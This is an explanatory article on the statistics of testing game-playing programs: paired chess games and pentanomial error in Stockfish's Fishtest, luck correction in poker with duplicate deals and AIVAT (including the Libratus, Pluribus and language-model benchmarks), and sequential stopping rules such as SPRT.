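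| Pairs with 0, ½, 1, 1½ and 2 points | 130, 455, 782, 570, 156 | 56, 13,748, 35,118, 14,214, 74 |
| Score | 52.0% | 50.2% |
| Standard error by games | 0.563 points | 0.100 points |
| Standard error by pairs | 0.555 points | 0.067 points |
| Correlation ρ | −0.03 | −0.56 |

In the Fishtest match, the new version leads by only 0.2 percentage points, or 1.4 Elo. By games, that is 2.0 standard errors above an even score, a borderline result. By pairs it is 3.0 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. To reach the same precision without using the pairs, the developers would have needed about 286,000 games. (Fishtest also stopped the match as soon as its stopping rule allowed, which affects how to read these numbers. A later section explains the rule.)

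The number of 2–0 results shows how strongly the two games of a pair are linked. If the games were independent, a program that won 25.7% of its games should have won both games in about 4,160 of the 63,210 pairs, but it did so in only 74. In the guide's example, independence predicts 171 such pairs, and there were 156.

Pollock notes in *Ptnml(0-2)* that the middle count doesn't separate pairs with two draws from pairs with one win each. Readers can work out the split from the totals, because each pair with ½ or 1½ points contains exactly one draw. Of the guide's 1,959 draws, 1,025 come from such pairs. The other 934 must come from 467 pairs with two draws, which leaves 315 pairs in which each side won once. In the Fishtest match, 18,067 pairs had one win each, more than twice as many as independent games would produce.

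The error margin and the "DrawRatio" in the output of such tests are easy to misread. Uski's *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* reports 50,000 games between Stockfish with and without tables of solved endgames. The result is −1.26 Elo, with a margin of ±1.46 calculated from the results of pairs. Calculating the margin from wins, draws and losses instead gives ±2.26. The "DrawRatio" of 57.4% is the share of pairs that ended 1–1, while 45.0% of the individual games were draws.

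### Where the correlation comes from

Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains that the formula with b² can also be used to estimate how far the openings typically are from fair (the root mean square of b) from the gap between the two models. The estimate is about 6 percentage points of score for the guide's example and about 27 for the Fishtest match, so the favoured side in that match typically scores around 77%.

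Pairing can save some games even when the openings are fairly balanced, because frequent draws leave little other variance. In a forum thread from before Fishtest adopted unbalanced openings, H. G. Muller objected that the effect should be tiny. He estimated that even openings whose advantage varied by half a pawn would require only about 6% more games without pairing. Michel Van den Bergh, a mathematician who worked on Fishtest's statistics, replied in *Do you test engines with or without using a book?* (2021) that Fishtest's openings at the time had a typical bias of 30 Elo, or 0.043 in score. Without draws, the squared bias, b², would be under 1% of the variance of 0.25. But 80% of the games were draws, which lowered the variance to 0.05 and raised b² to 3.7% of it. For an older, less balanced opening book, he estimated that pairing would save about 15%.

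The correlation could also arise because two versions of the same engine play similar games from the same opening. Van den Bergh raised this possibility in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (2019), another forum thread, and Kai Laskos tested it. When two identical copies of Stockfish searched a fixed number of positions per move, every pair ended 1–1 because the second game repeated the moves of the first. Any real difference between the versions largely removed this effect. Pairing reduced the variance by 12% both for two successive versions and for two that were far apart. If similarity were the main cause, the successive versions should have shown a stronger correlation.

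Van den Bergh calculated that the bias of the openings would have to vary by about 81 Elo to explain a correlation of −0.15. Laskos then played 100 games from each of 100 random openings in the book and estimated the true variation at about 70 Elo. He called these results "very rough", but they make biased openings the more likely explanation.

### Why the strongest engines start from unfair positions

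Two engines that never lose from a balanced opening will draw every game, even if one is better. An opening so bad for Black that White always wins is just as useless, because every pair then ends with one win each. The best openings for testing are close to the line between a win and a draw, where a small mistake can change the result. From such an opening, the slightly stronger engine will more often win with White and draw with Black, scoring 1½ points out of 2.

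Larry Kaufman, who works on the engine Komodo, made this case in *Testing depend largely on good Openings* (2022). The top five engines on one rating list were within 4 Elo of each other, and he thought unbalanced openings might widen such a gap to 40 Elo or more. Another forum member, Marco Giorgio, objected that the best engines can still lose from balanced openings. He cited a match in which Stockfish 15 beat Komodo Dragon 3 with 13 wins, 137 draws and no losses. On another list, the two engines had drawn all 68 of their games. Kaufman looked at a sample of the openings from the first match and found a few that gave White an advantage of nearly a pawn, about twice the normal size. He guessed that the 13 wins came from these few. If so, the match supports his argument, but he didn't check.

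In August 2021, Fishtest switched to a set of unbalanced openings by Stefan Pohl. Pohl (2021), in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, expected the share of draws to fall from around 90% to around 50%. In the November 2025 test, the share of draws was 49%.

The advantage in these openings is almost entirely White's. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, reports 27,000 games between Stockfish 19 and nine other engines or versions, with 30 minutes per engine plus 5 seconds per move. White won 36.5% of the games and Black won 39, or 0.1%. A tester who gave one engine White in every game would overestimate its strength by 132 Elo because of the openings, so swapping sides is essential here.

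Unbalanced openings must help by producing larger differences in score, because they don't make results less noisy. After pairing, the variance per game is about 0.056 in the November 2025 test, compared with about 0.048 for the balanced openings that Van den Bergh described. The large saving in the Fishtest example is only the difference between two ways of analysing the same games, not what the developers gained by changing the openings.

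To measure that gain, Stockfish's developers match the engine against itself, giving one side 30% more time, and compare that side's lead with the noise for each set of openings. Based on tests of 60,000 games each, Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* concludes that unbalanced openings are "definitely better" for testing engines. Using the same program for both players is sensible. A match between the current version and an older one would favour whichever openings the developers had been using, because they had kept the changes that did well from those openings.

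Relying on any one set of openings has the drawback of the same selection effect. Changes that help in sharp, one-sided positions are more likely to pass, and some may help less in ordinary games. *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening* quotes Joost VandeVondele, a Stockfish maintainer, who had found a case where the Elo gain differed considerably between a traditional set and Pohl's. He still considered the overall experience good.

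Openings can also be too unbalanced. Pohl advises testers to choose openings with a smaller White advantage if fewer than 45% of their games are draws, because otherwise the rating differences shrink. Kaufman points out that if the favoured side never loses, the stronger engine can at best win one game and draw the other in each pair. This limits its score to 75%, or a lead of 191 Elo, however much stronger it is.

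### What "wins four times as many game pairs as it loses" means

Stockfish's release announcements give two figures for each new version, an Elo gain and a ratio of game pairs. As Pohl explains in *SPCC*, a forum thread, an engine wins a pair if it takes at least 1½ of the 2 points. A 1–1 result is a drawn pair, and the ratio leaves it out:

pair ratio = (pairs with 1½ or 2 points) / (pairs with 0 or ½ point)

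Uski (2025), in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, reports a match of 2,451 pairs between a development version and Stockfish 17. The development version scored 0 points in 0 pairs, ½ in 183, 1 in 1,495, 1½ in 770 and 2 in 3. It won 773 pairs and lost 183, a ratio of 4.22, but it won only 32% of all pairs because 61% were drawn. Its score was 56.0%, a lead of 42 Elo.

| New version | Compared with | Elo gain | Pairs won per pair lost |
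|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | 15 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | its predecessor | up to 27 | over 2 |
| Stockfish 17 | 16 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | its predecessor | up to 20 | close to 2 |
| Stockfish 18 | 17 | up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | 18 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

Stockfish 16 gained about as much Elo as Stockfish 18 but had three times its pair ratio. This is possible because the ratio ignores drawn pairs. Suppose that no pair ends 2–0. A won pair then averages ¾ of a point per game and a lost pair ¼, so the score is ½ + (share of pairs won − share lost)/4. The Elo gain therefore depends on the difference between the two shares, while the pair ratio is the share won divided by the share lost.

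| Pairs won | Pairs drawn | Pairs lost | Pair ratio | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.7% | 21.0% | 26.3% | 2 | 46 |
| 35.1% | 56.1% | 8.8% | 4 | 46 |
| 28.7% | 68.9% | 2.4% | 12 | 46 |
| 4.0% | 95.0% | 1.0% | 4 | 5 |

Neither figure can therefore replace the other, and readers need all five counts to compare versions. The ratio also becomes unstable when one side loses few pairs. In Uski's example, with 183 lost pairs, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 3.6 to 5.0.

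The words "up to" in the announcements suggest that the figures are the best of several results, and the two figures for a release may not come from the same match. In Pohl's slower games, Stockfish 19 was only about 30 Elo ahead of Stockfish 18, rather than 44.

Some testers convert pair results to Elo as if each pair were a single game. In a 20,000-game match from September 2025, Next Chess Move lists a development version of Stockfish as 106 Elo ahead by the usual method and 232 Elo ahead by pairs. The two figures are on different scales, and only the usual one predicts the score in a game. The larger figure provides hardly any more evidence that the development version is stronger. The score by pairs is 106 standard errors above 50%, and the score by games is 104 standard errors above 50% when the standard error accounts for the pairing.

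### What counts as an independent result

All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent, which repeated games are not. Two deterministic programs can play only two different games from each start, one for each assignment of sides. With ten openings, every game after the twentieth repeats an earlier one, but the calculated standard error would keep shrinking as if every game were new.

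Programs with a little randomness have a milder form of the same problem, because their games from one opening may differ in detail but still tend to end the same way. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) took its chess openings from a short list used in computer championships and had each pair of programs play every opening with both colours, which is fair to both sides. But if a tester plays many pairs of games from a list like this, results from the same opening may be correlated. It is then safer to average the results for each opening and treat the openings as the sample.

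A large set of starts avoids this problem. Van den Bergh says Fishtest gave up its older opening book partly because it had too few positions for long tests. That book had 40,456 positions, fewer than the 63,210 pairs in the November 2025 match.

The unit of analysis is the pair, not the game, even if every start is new. Treating games as independent makes the interval too wide when ρ is negative, which wastes games but rarely produces a false claim. When ρ is positive, the interval is too narrow and false positives become more common. Analysis by pairs is correct in both cases, so a tester doesn't need to know the sign of ρ in advance.

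The same rule applies to other methods of calculating uncertainty. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a combat game between two teams of five programs and gives Elo ratings with confidence intervals, based on games in which the teams swap ends. A bootstrap for such ratings should draw whole pairs at random, because drawing single games would treat the two games in a pair as independent. In games with three or four seats, the equivalent unit is a full set of games in which each program takes each seat.

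Many paired games can give good evidence about one trained program, but they count as a single result for the method used to train it. Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, tested an additional training signal in GuanDan, a card game for two teams of two. Over 1,000 pairs of matches with the teams swapped, one program trained with the signal clearly beat its counterpart trained without it. When they repeated the training with five new seeds, the signal did not help in any of the five.

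## Separating skill from luck in poker and other games of chance

Playing each deal twice with the seats swapped removes some of the luck in a card game, but a lot remains in poker. Poker researchers have therefore developed methods that estimate how much luck affected each player's result and subtract that estimate from the result.

### Chips per hand

A program can win most of its poker hands and still lose the match, because one hand may be worth half a big blind and another a whole stack of chips. Testers therefore count chips instead of wins. The usual unit is *bb/100*, the number of big blinds won per hundred hands. Research papers often use thousandths of a big blind per hand, and ten of those equal 1 bb/100. According to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), strong professionals win about 5 bb/100.

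The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2017, reset both players' stacks to their starting size after every hand, as *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) explains. This lets testers treat each hand as a separate result, whereas in an ordinary game the chips won in one hand affect the next.

Most hands end with a small pot, but in a few both players bet everything they have, and these hands account for much of the variance. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, had a program play a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against a copy of itself. Players in this game may bet any number of their chips, and each started every hand with 100 big blinds. The standard deviation of a single hand's result was 13.0 big blinds.

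An edge of 5 bb/100 is only 0.05 big blinds per hand, so the noise in one hand is 260 times as large as the edge. In chess without draws, the noise in one game is only about seven times as large as a 50 Elo edge. The sample-size formula for 80% power gives:

n ≈ 7.84 · (13.0 / 0.05)² ≈ 530,000 hands

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, report that professionals played about 180 hands an hour with four tables open at once. At that pace, 530,000 hands would take one person more than 2,900 hours.

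The experiment by Burch and colleagues also shows how slowly the luck averages out. The two copies were equally strong, but after a million hands one of them was still 1.9 bb/100 ahead.

### Duplicate poker

In *duplicate poker*, the players replay each deal with the cards reversed. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) gives an example: one human holds a pair of aces against the computer's kings and wins $5,000, while in another room the human's partner holds the kings against the computer's aces and loses $10,000. The humans lost $5,000 overall with the same cards as the computer, so the computer played this deal better.

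The first computer poker competition used this method in 2006, for a version of hold'em with fixed bet sizes. In its main tournament, each pair of programs played 40,000 hands, divided into 20 "duplicate match pairs" of two 1,000-hand matches each (Littman and Zinkevich, 2006, *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*). The organisers reset the programs after every match so that a program couldn't remember the cards when it played the same cards from the other side.

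The 20 pairs also gave the organisers a direct estimate of the uncertainty. The winner, Hyperborean, beat the runner-up, BluffBot, by 0.051 small bets per hand with a standard error of 0.017, so its lead was three standard errors. The same tournament produced a cycle in which BluffBot beat Monash BPP, Monash BPP beat Teddy and Teddy beat BluffBot, each by more than six standard errors.

Duplicate deals only modestly reduce the number of hands needed in no-limit poker. Lisý and Bowling combined them with a second technique, which averages over all the hands the opponent could hold, and together the two narrowed their confidence intervals by only about 20%, enough to reach the same precision with about 36% fewer hands. Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, point out that the main weakness of duplicate deals is that the rest of the hand is no longer comparable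 once the players act differently in the two versions. If one player folds a pair of tens at once and the other plays them to the end for a whole stack, the cards that come later affect only the second result.

One person can't play both sides of a deal, because a person's memory can't be reset like a program's. Billings and Kan note that the player would recognise the hand and remember how it ended. The player would then know the opponent's cards, and often the shared cards still to come. Organisers therefore need two people for every deal, and the result measures the pair's combined performance rather than either person's.

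### Claudico and Libratus

In the spring of 2015, four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em each played 20,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. The organisers grouped the humans into two pairs and split each pair between two rooms. Partners played the same deals, but each held the cards that Claudico held against the other. Ganzfried, who helped to build Claudico, reports that the humans won by 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands.

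Over two weeks, four experts beat Claudico by almost twice a strong professional's usual edge, but the result was significant only at the 90% level, not at 95%. Even with 80,000 hands and mirrored deals, the standard error must have been about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. The humans were probably better than Claudico, but the match didn't quite establish it.

The university tried again in January 2017 with a new program, Libratus. Two teams of two professionals again played mirrored hands, 120,000 in total over 20 days. Libratus finished ahead by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. With a big blind of $100, that is 14.7 bb/100. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) reports a p-value of 0.0002 for the result and says that Libratus beat each of the four players individually.

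The p-value treats all the hands as independent repetitions of one contest, but both sides changed during the match. The professionals studied the program together between sessions, and each night the developers used a supercomputer to repair the three most important weaknesses the humans had found. Still, the standard error would have to be about twice as large before the result stopped being significant at the 5% level, so the match is strong evidence that Libratus was better than these four players.

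### Control variates

A *control variate* is a second quantity, measured in the same game, whose true average the tester already knows. Suppose X is a player's result in a hand and W is a measure of how good the player's cards were. The tester can calculate the average of W over all possible deals, which is written ω, without playing any games. If W is above ω in some hand, the player got better cards than usual, and the tester lowers the result accordingly:

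corrected result = X − c · (W − ω)

The constant c sets the size of the adjustment. Over many hands W − ω averages zero, so the corrected result has the same average as X for any fixed c. Its variance does depend on c:

variance = Var(X) + c² · Var(W) − 2c · Cov(X, W)

The best choice is c = Cov(X, W) / Var(W). Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the variance that remains, where ρ is the correlation between X and W:

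smallest variance = (1 − ρ²) · Var(X)

The correlation has to be high for this to help much. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of hands needed by 25%, while a 90% reduction requires a correlation of about 0.95. The quality of the starting cards alone can't provide a correlation that high, because much of the luck in a poker hand comes later. Poker researchers therefore make a separate correction for every random event in the hand.

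### A one-card example

For each random event, the tester needs an estimate of the player's expected winnings after each possible outcome. These estimates are called a *value function*. The tester takes the estimate for the outcome that occurred and subtracts the average estimate across all possible outcomes. The correction then subtracts this difference from the player's actual winnings.

In an example hand from Billings and Kan, Alfred has an ace and a king, and Betty has a seven and a six. The four shared cards on the table include a king, a five and a three. Alfred has a pair of kings and Betty has nothing, but a four would complete her straight. Each has put 7 small bets into the pot. The last shared card is a four, both players bet again, and Alfred loses 11 small bets.

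Only 4 of the 44 cards that could have come were fours. Under a simple value function that ignores the last round of betting, Alfred loses 7 if a four comes and wins 7 otherwise. The function's average value before the card is (40 · 7 − 4 · 7)/44, or 5.73. The four that came was worth −7, so Alfred's luck was −7 − 5.73, or −12.73. Subtracting this from his result of −11 gives +1.73, a small win that better reflects how he played.

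To check the average, suppose Betty gives up whenever she misses, so Alfred wins 7. The table compares his actual results with two corrected versions. One uses the simple value function, and the other uses a deliberately foolish one that assigns Alfred +10 for a four and 0 for any other card.

| Last card | Probability | Actual result | Corrected, simple values | Corrected, foolish values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
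| A four | 4/44 | −11 | +1.73 | −20.09 |
| Any other card | 40/44 | +7 | +5.73 | +7.91 |
| Average | | 5.36 | 5.36 | 5.36 |
| Standard deviation | | 5.2 | 1.1 | 8.0 |

All three columns have the same average, and the correction is unbiased even when the estimates are poor. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and estimated value vᵢ, the estimated value of the outcome that occurs averages Σ pᵢvᵢ over many hands. The tester subtracts this sum from the estimated value to get the luck term, so the luck terms average zero whatever the values are. But poor estimates can leave the variance high or even increase it, as the foolish values do here.

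Burch and colleagues point out that an unbiased correction method also protects against manipulation, because players can't raise their expected score by adapting their play to it.

The same subtraction works for dice. In backgammon, both players see the whole position, and a strong program can estimate its value by playing it out many times. Testers can use these estimates to correct for lucky and unlucky rolls and to grade each move against the best one available.

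Grading moves directly is much harder in poker because a good decision depends on cards the player can't see. Billings and Kan initially used a tool that compared each decision with the best one for a player who could see all the cards. In one example, it penalised a player for betting a pair of kings on the last round, although the bet was reasonable. They replaced it with DIVAT, which compares both players with the same realistic pattern of betting. They and three colleagues later proved that DIVAT is unbiased.

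### How AIVAT works

AIVAT, which stands for action-informed value assessment tool, extends this idea from the cards to the players' decisions. It requires the full strategy of at least one player, which testers usually have when that player is a program. Its estimate has three parts:

1. For every card dealt, it subtracts the luck as in the example.
2. It does the same for the program's own random choices. Suppose a program calls a certain bet half the time and folds otherwise, and the record of the hand shows that the opponent was bluffing. If it happened to call, it was lucky, and AIVAT subtracts the estimated difference between calling and the average of calling and folding.
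3. It replaces the program's actual cards with all the cards it could have held. The opponent can't see those cards and would have acted in the same way, so the tester can calculate how each alternative hand would have ended and average the results. Each hand counts in proportion to how likely the program was to hold it and play this way.

An older method called MIVAT makes only the first correction. In the experiment by Burch and colleagues with two copies of one program, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by more than a factor of three. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT reduced it by about nine tenths.

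| Method | Standard deviation per hand | Hands to detect 5 bb/100 with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 13.0 bb | 530,000 |
| MIVAT (cards only) | 10.6 bb | 360,000 |
| MIVAT plus averaging over possible hands | 8.0 bb | 200,000 |
| AIVAT | 4.0 bb | 51,000 |

The reduction was this large even with a crude value function, which came from a much smaller version of the game that did not distinguish between most card situations. When the same program played a much stronger opponent, the standard deviation still fell by 68%.

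Good value estimates can remove almost all the luck. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 99.8% when both players used the strategy that had produced the estimates. The reduction was 75% against an opponent that called or raised at random, because the estimates were less accurate for that style of play. The tenfold reduction in the number of hands needed is therefore typical for no-limit hold'em but not guaranteed.

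AIVAT can also test a program against one human without replaying any deals, because it needs only the program's strategy. It can't correct for the luck in the human's random choices, since nobody knows their probabilities. DeepStack's developers used AIVAT when they invited 33 professionals to play 3,000 hands each. Only 11 finished, but the 44,852 hands played were more than enough to show that the program was ahead. *DeepStack* reports that the program won 49 bb/100 and that the corrected margin was more than 20 standard errors from zero.

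A smaller match shows how the correction changes a single result. Dong Kim, one of the professionals who had faced Libratus, played 7,500 hands against the program described in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020). He lost 35.8 bb/100 in chips, with a standard error of 18.8. After correction, his loss was 16.5, with a standard error of 6.9. The corrected loss is less than half as large, but it is stronger evidence that he was the weaker player because it is 2.4 standard errors from zero instead of 1.9. Kim's pay depended on the corrected score, so he had little reason to gamble on lucky cards.

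### Pluribus: behind in chips, ahead after correction

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, against professionals who had each won at least $1 million. Five humans at a time, from a group of 13, played 10,000 hands with one copy of Pluribus, which finished with a net loss of chips.

| Measure | Pluribus's result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | −7.0 bb/100 | 8.8 |
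| After AIVAT | +4.8 bb/100 | 2.5 |

The uncorrected figures come from Kim and Sandholm. The uncorrected result was compatible with anything from a heavy loss to a large win, so it is not suspicious that a statistical correction turned a loss into a win. The correction moved the result by 11.8 bb/100, only about 1.4 times the expected standard error of such a change.

Pluribus's corrected win rate of 4.8 bb/100 has a one-sided p-value of 0.028, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. Even after correction, a few hands made a noticeable difference. The humans played 13 more hands than planned, and including them would have raised the win rate to 5.1 bb/100. The researchers left them out, which was right because they had fixed the number of hands in advance.

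The Pluribus researchers couldn't use AIVAT to rank the individual humans. Most of the hands a human played barely involved Pluribus, so those hands contained few decisions with known probabilities.

In a second experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias separately played 5,000 hands each against five copies of Pluribus. To reduce the effect of luck further, the researchers replayed every hand with a sixth copy in the human's seat, as in duplicate poker, and subtracted its result from the human's. This doesn't bias the comparison because the sixth copy's true average against copies of itself is zero.

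The two humans lost 3.3 bb/100 on average, with a standard error of 1.5 and a one-sided p-value of 0.014. Elias lost 4.0 (standard error 2.2) and Ferguson lost 2.5 (standard error 2.0), so the experiment doesn't show which of them played better. Pluribus came out ahead in both experiments, and together they are fairly convincing evidence that it was stronger than these professionals.

### When the value function has seen the results

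The proof that the correction is unbiased assumes that the tester chose the value function without looking at the results. In Alfred's hand, a tester who already knew that the last card was a four could declare that a four is worth −110 to Alfred and every other card is worth 0. The average before the card is then −10, his luck is −100, and his corrected result is a win of 89 small bets. The correction would still be unbiased over many new hands, but here the tester chose it to fit a result already known.

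Kim and Sandholm did this systematically with the 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment. They gave each situation in the data its own adjustable value and had a computer search for values that served a chosen purpose. They could correct only for the cards because they didn't know Pluribus's probabilities.

In one experiment, a computer searched for the values that made the results vary least. White and Bowling, who introduced MIVAT in 2009, had recommended this goal for fitting a simpler value function. According to the corrected results, all 14 players, including Pluribus, won more than 200 bb/100, with standard errors of 2.5 to 11.3. They cannot all have won, because every chip one player wins comes from another.

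In another experiment, the computer searched for values that made a chosen player appear to win, and then for values that made the same player appear to lose. It found both for every player. All 28 p-values were below 10⁻⁶³, far smaller than any honest poker experiment could produce.

The remedy is to finalize the value function before anyone sees the hands being evaluated. A tester can derive it from games the program played against itself, as Burch and colleagues did, or fit it to other hands. Kim and Sandholm know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they stress that the original Pluribus results were correct. Readers can check that a tester followed the rule only if the tester reports where the value function came from and when it was finalized.

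The researchers propose further reducing the number of hands needed by giving less weight to hands with more uncertain value estimates. In the Pluribus data, this reduced the standard error from 9.9 to 7.5 bb/100, which they equate to needing 43% fewer hands.

The 43% reduction in standard error is relative to the same method without weights, which did worse than counting chips. Compared with counting chips, which had a standard error of 8.8, the reduction is about 27%. The original AIVAT analysis was far more precise, with a standard error of 2.5, because it used Pluribus's probabilities.

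Weighting can also introduce bias. If large pots are the hardest to value, they get the least weight, which underrates players who do well in them. The researchers estimate this bias at about 0.3 bb/100 here, much less than the reduction in the standard error. They also argue that their method is unbiased if its statistical assumptions hold. The approach is promising where good value estimates are scarce, but testers should check the bias each time.

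### Language models against GTO Wizard AI

Luck correction has made it affordable to test language models at poker. The GTO Wizard Benchmark, published in March 2026, uses AIVAT to measure how programs do against GTO Wizard AI, which had beaten Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues had each language model play 5,000 hands with stacks of 200 big blinds. All of them lost, and GPT-5.3 with extra-high reasoning did best at −16 ± 3 bb/100.

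| Player | Chips, bb/100 | Corrected, bb/100 | Printed ± | Listed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 | −18.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
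| Gemini 3 Pro | −44.7 | −30.1 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| Always fold | −63.1 | −64.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 15.1 | 7.7 |

Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, finished ahead of GTO Wizard AI in chips. Without the correction for luck, a tester might have concluded that they had beaten a superhuman program.

The benchmark lists each part of the correction to GPT-5.4's result. GPT-5.4 won 29.1 bb/100 in chips. Averaging over all the hands GTO Wizard AI could have held reduces this to 5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards leaves −4.1, and subtracting another 13.8 for GTO Wizard AI's random choices, which happened to favour GPT-5.4, gives −17.8.

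The meaning of the ± is unclear. Provost and colleagues call it the standard deviation of the match. But for Claude, Gemini, Grok 4 and the player who always folds, the main table's ± figure is about 1.96 times the standard deviation in the detailed table, which would make it a 95% margin. For GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 with extra-high reasoning, the two figures are the same. So one of the two tables mixes two kinds of error. If the listed standard deviations are all standard errors, the 95% interval for the best model runs from about −22 to −10, twice as wide as it would be if "± 3" were a 95% margin.

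Under either reading, the results don't reliably rank the top five models. GPT-5.3 with extra-high reasoning leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.2 bb/100, and the standard error of that difference is between 5 and 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are also too close to each other to rank, but both are clearly behind GPT-5.3 with extra-high reasoning. The results don't show that Grok 4 plays better than someone who folds every hand.

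The benchmark orders players by the lower end of their 95% intervals, which favours those with more precise results. This is why always folding ranks above Grok 4 despite a slightly worse score. (The player who always folds loses less than 75 bb/100 here, presumably because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first.)

Ranking closely matched models costs a lot, even with AIVAT's luck correction. The most expensive run, GPT-5.4 with extra-high reasoning, cost $1,915 and took 636 hours. To detect a true gap of 1.8 bb/100 between it and the best model with 80% power, each would need to play about 280,000 hands. At the same price per hand, GPT-5.4's hands alone would cost over $100,000, and about ten times as much without AIVAT.

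In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested newer models against the same baseline in April and May 2026. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 (standard error 2.5) and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 (standard error 2.8). GPT-5.5 had the best score of any model with such a prompt, but its lead of 2.8 bb/100 over GPT-5.3 is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is 3.9.

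The researchers then gave the models advice for each situation from a library written by poker experts, and limited the models to sensible actions.

| Model | Ordinary prompt, bb/100 | With expert advice, bb/100 | Improvement | Standard error of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 | 12.4 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

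The improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are significant at the 5% level, but the one for Claude Opus 4.7 could easily be luck. The expert rules without any language model lost 13.2 bb/100, the same as GPT-5.5 without the rules. GPT-5.5 with the rules' advice did better than either alone, so both seem to contribute.

AIVAT removes luck from these scores, but they still measure play against only one opponent. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents' habits, and Provost and colleagues suspect that the language models are much more exploitable than their losses suggest. They found that the models mix their actions too little, so a player who studied them could often guess their cards from their bets.

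## Stopping a match when the evidence suffices

Once one program is far ahead, further games add little, and the tester could use the computer time to compare more evenly matched programs. But stopping as soon as the lead is statistically significant is unreliable, because each check of the score is another chance for a significant lead to arise by luck.

### Repeated looks

Suppose two equally strong programs play 1,000 games, and the tester checks for a difference at the 5% level after every 100. A single check has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the tester stops at the first significant result, so a false positive at any of the ten checks ends the match with the wrong conclusion. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated that the chance of a false positive rises to about 14% with five checks and 19% with ten.

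When programs play each other automatically, it is easy to check the result after every game. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated this by testing a fair coin for bias after every toss. A fair coin behaves like a match without draws between equal programs. The test had wrongly declared the coin biased in 17% of runs by the 50th toss, 23% by the 100th and 26% by the 150th.

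If there is no limit on the number of games, the tester will always name a winner eventually. Cauwet and Teytaud (2018) point out in *Surprising strategies obtained by stochastic optimization in partially observable games* that when the two programs are close in strength, the named winner can be the weaker one almost half the time.

A stricter threshold solves the problem if the tester fixes the number of looks in advance. In *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, Gluud and Thorlund (2025) describe a table that McPherson published for doctors running clinical trials, in which ten looks, each at the 1.07% level, give an overall false-positive rate of 5%. In *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024) instead require a lead to be significant at several looks, so each look can use a milder threshold. But no constant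 threshold works for a match with no planned end.

### The sequential probability ratio test

Engine developers mostly use the *sequential probability ratio test*, or SPRT, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. It allows a look after every game. The tester chooses two hypotheses about the new version's true score against the old one. Under H0 the score is s₀, for example 50%, and under H1 it is a higher value s₁. The test then repeats three steps:

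1. Play a game or a batch of games.
2. Calculate how probable all the results so far would be under each hypothesis, and divide the probability under H1 by the one under H0. This is the *likelihood ratio*.
3. Accept H1 if the ratio is high enough, accept H0 if it is low enough, and otherwise play on.

It is easier to work with the logarithm of this ratio, the *log-likelihood ratio* or LLR, because each game then adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If α is the false-positive rate and β is the chance of missing a true H1, the limits are:

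upper limit = ln((1 − β)/α), lower limit = ln(β/(1 − α))

With 5% for both errors, these are ln(19) and −ln(19), or ±2.94.

Suppose there are no draws, s₀ is 50% and s₁ is 55%. A win adds ln(0.55/0.50), or 0.095, to the LLR, and a loss subtracts 0.105. After 115 wins and 85 losses the LLR is 2.0, so the match continues, although this lead would be significant in an ordinary test of 200 games. Ten more wins in a row would take the LLR past 2.94.

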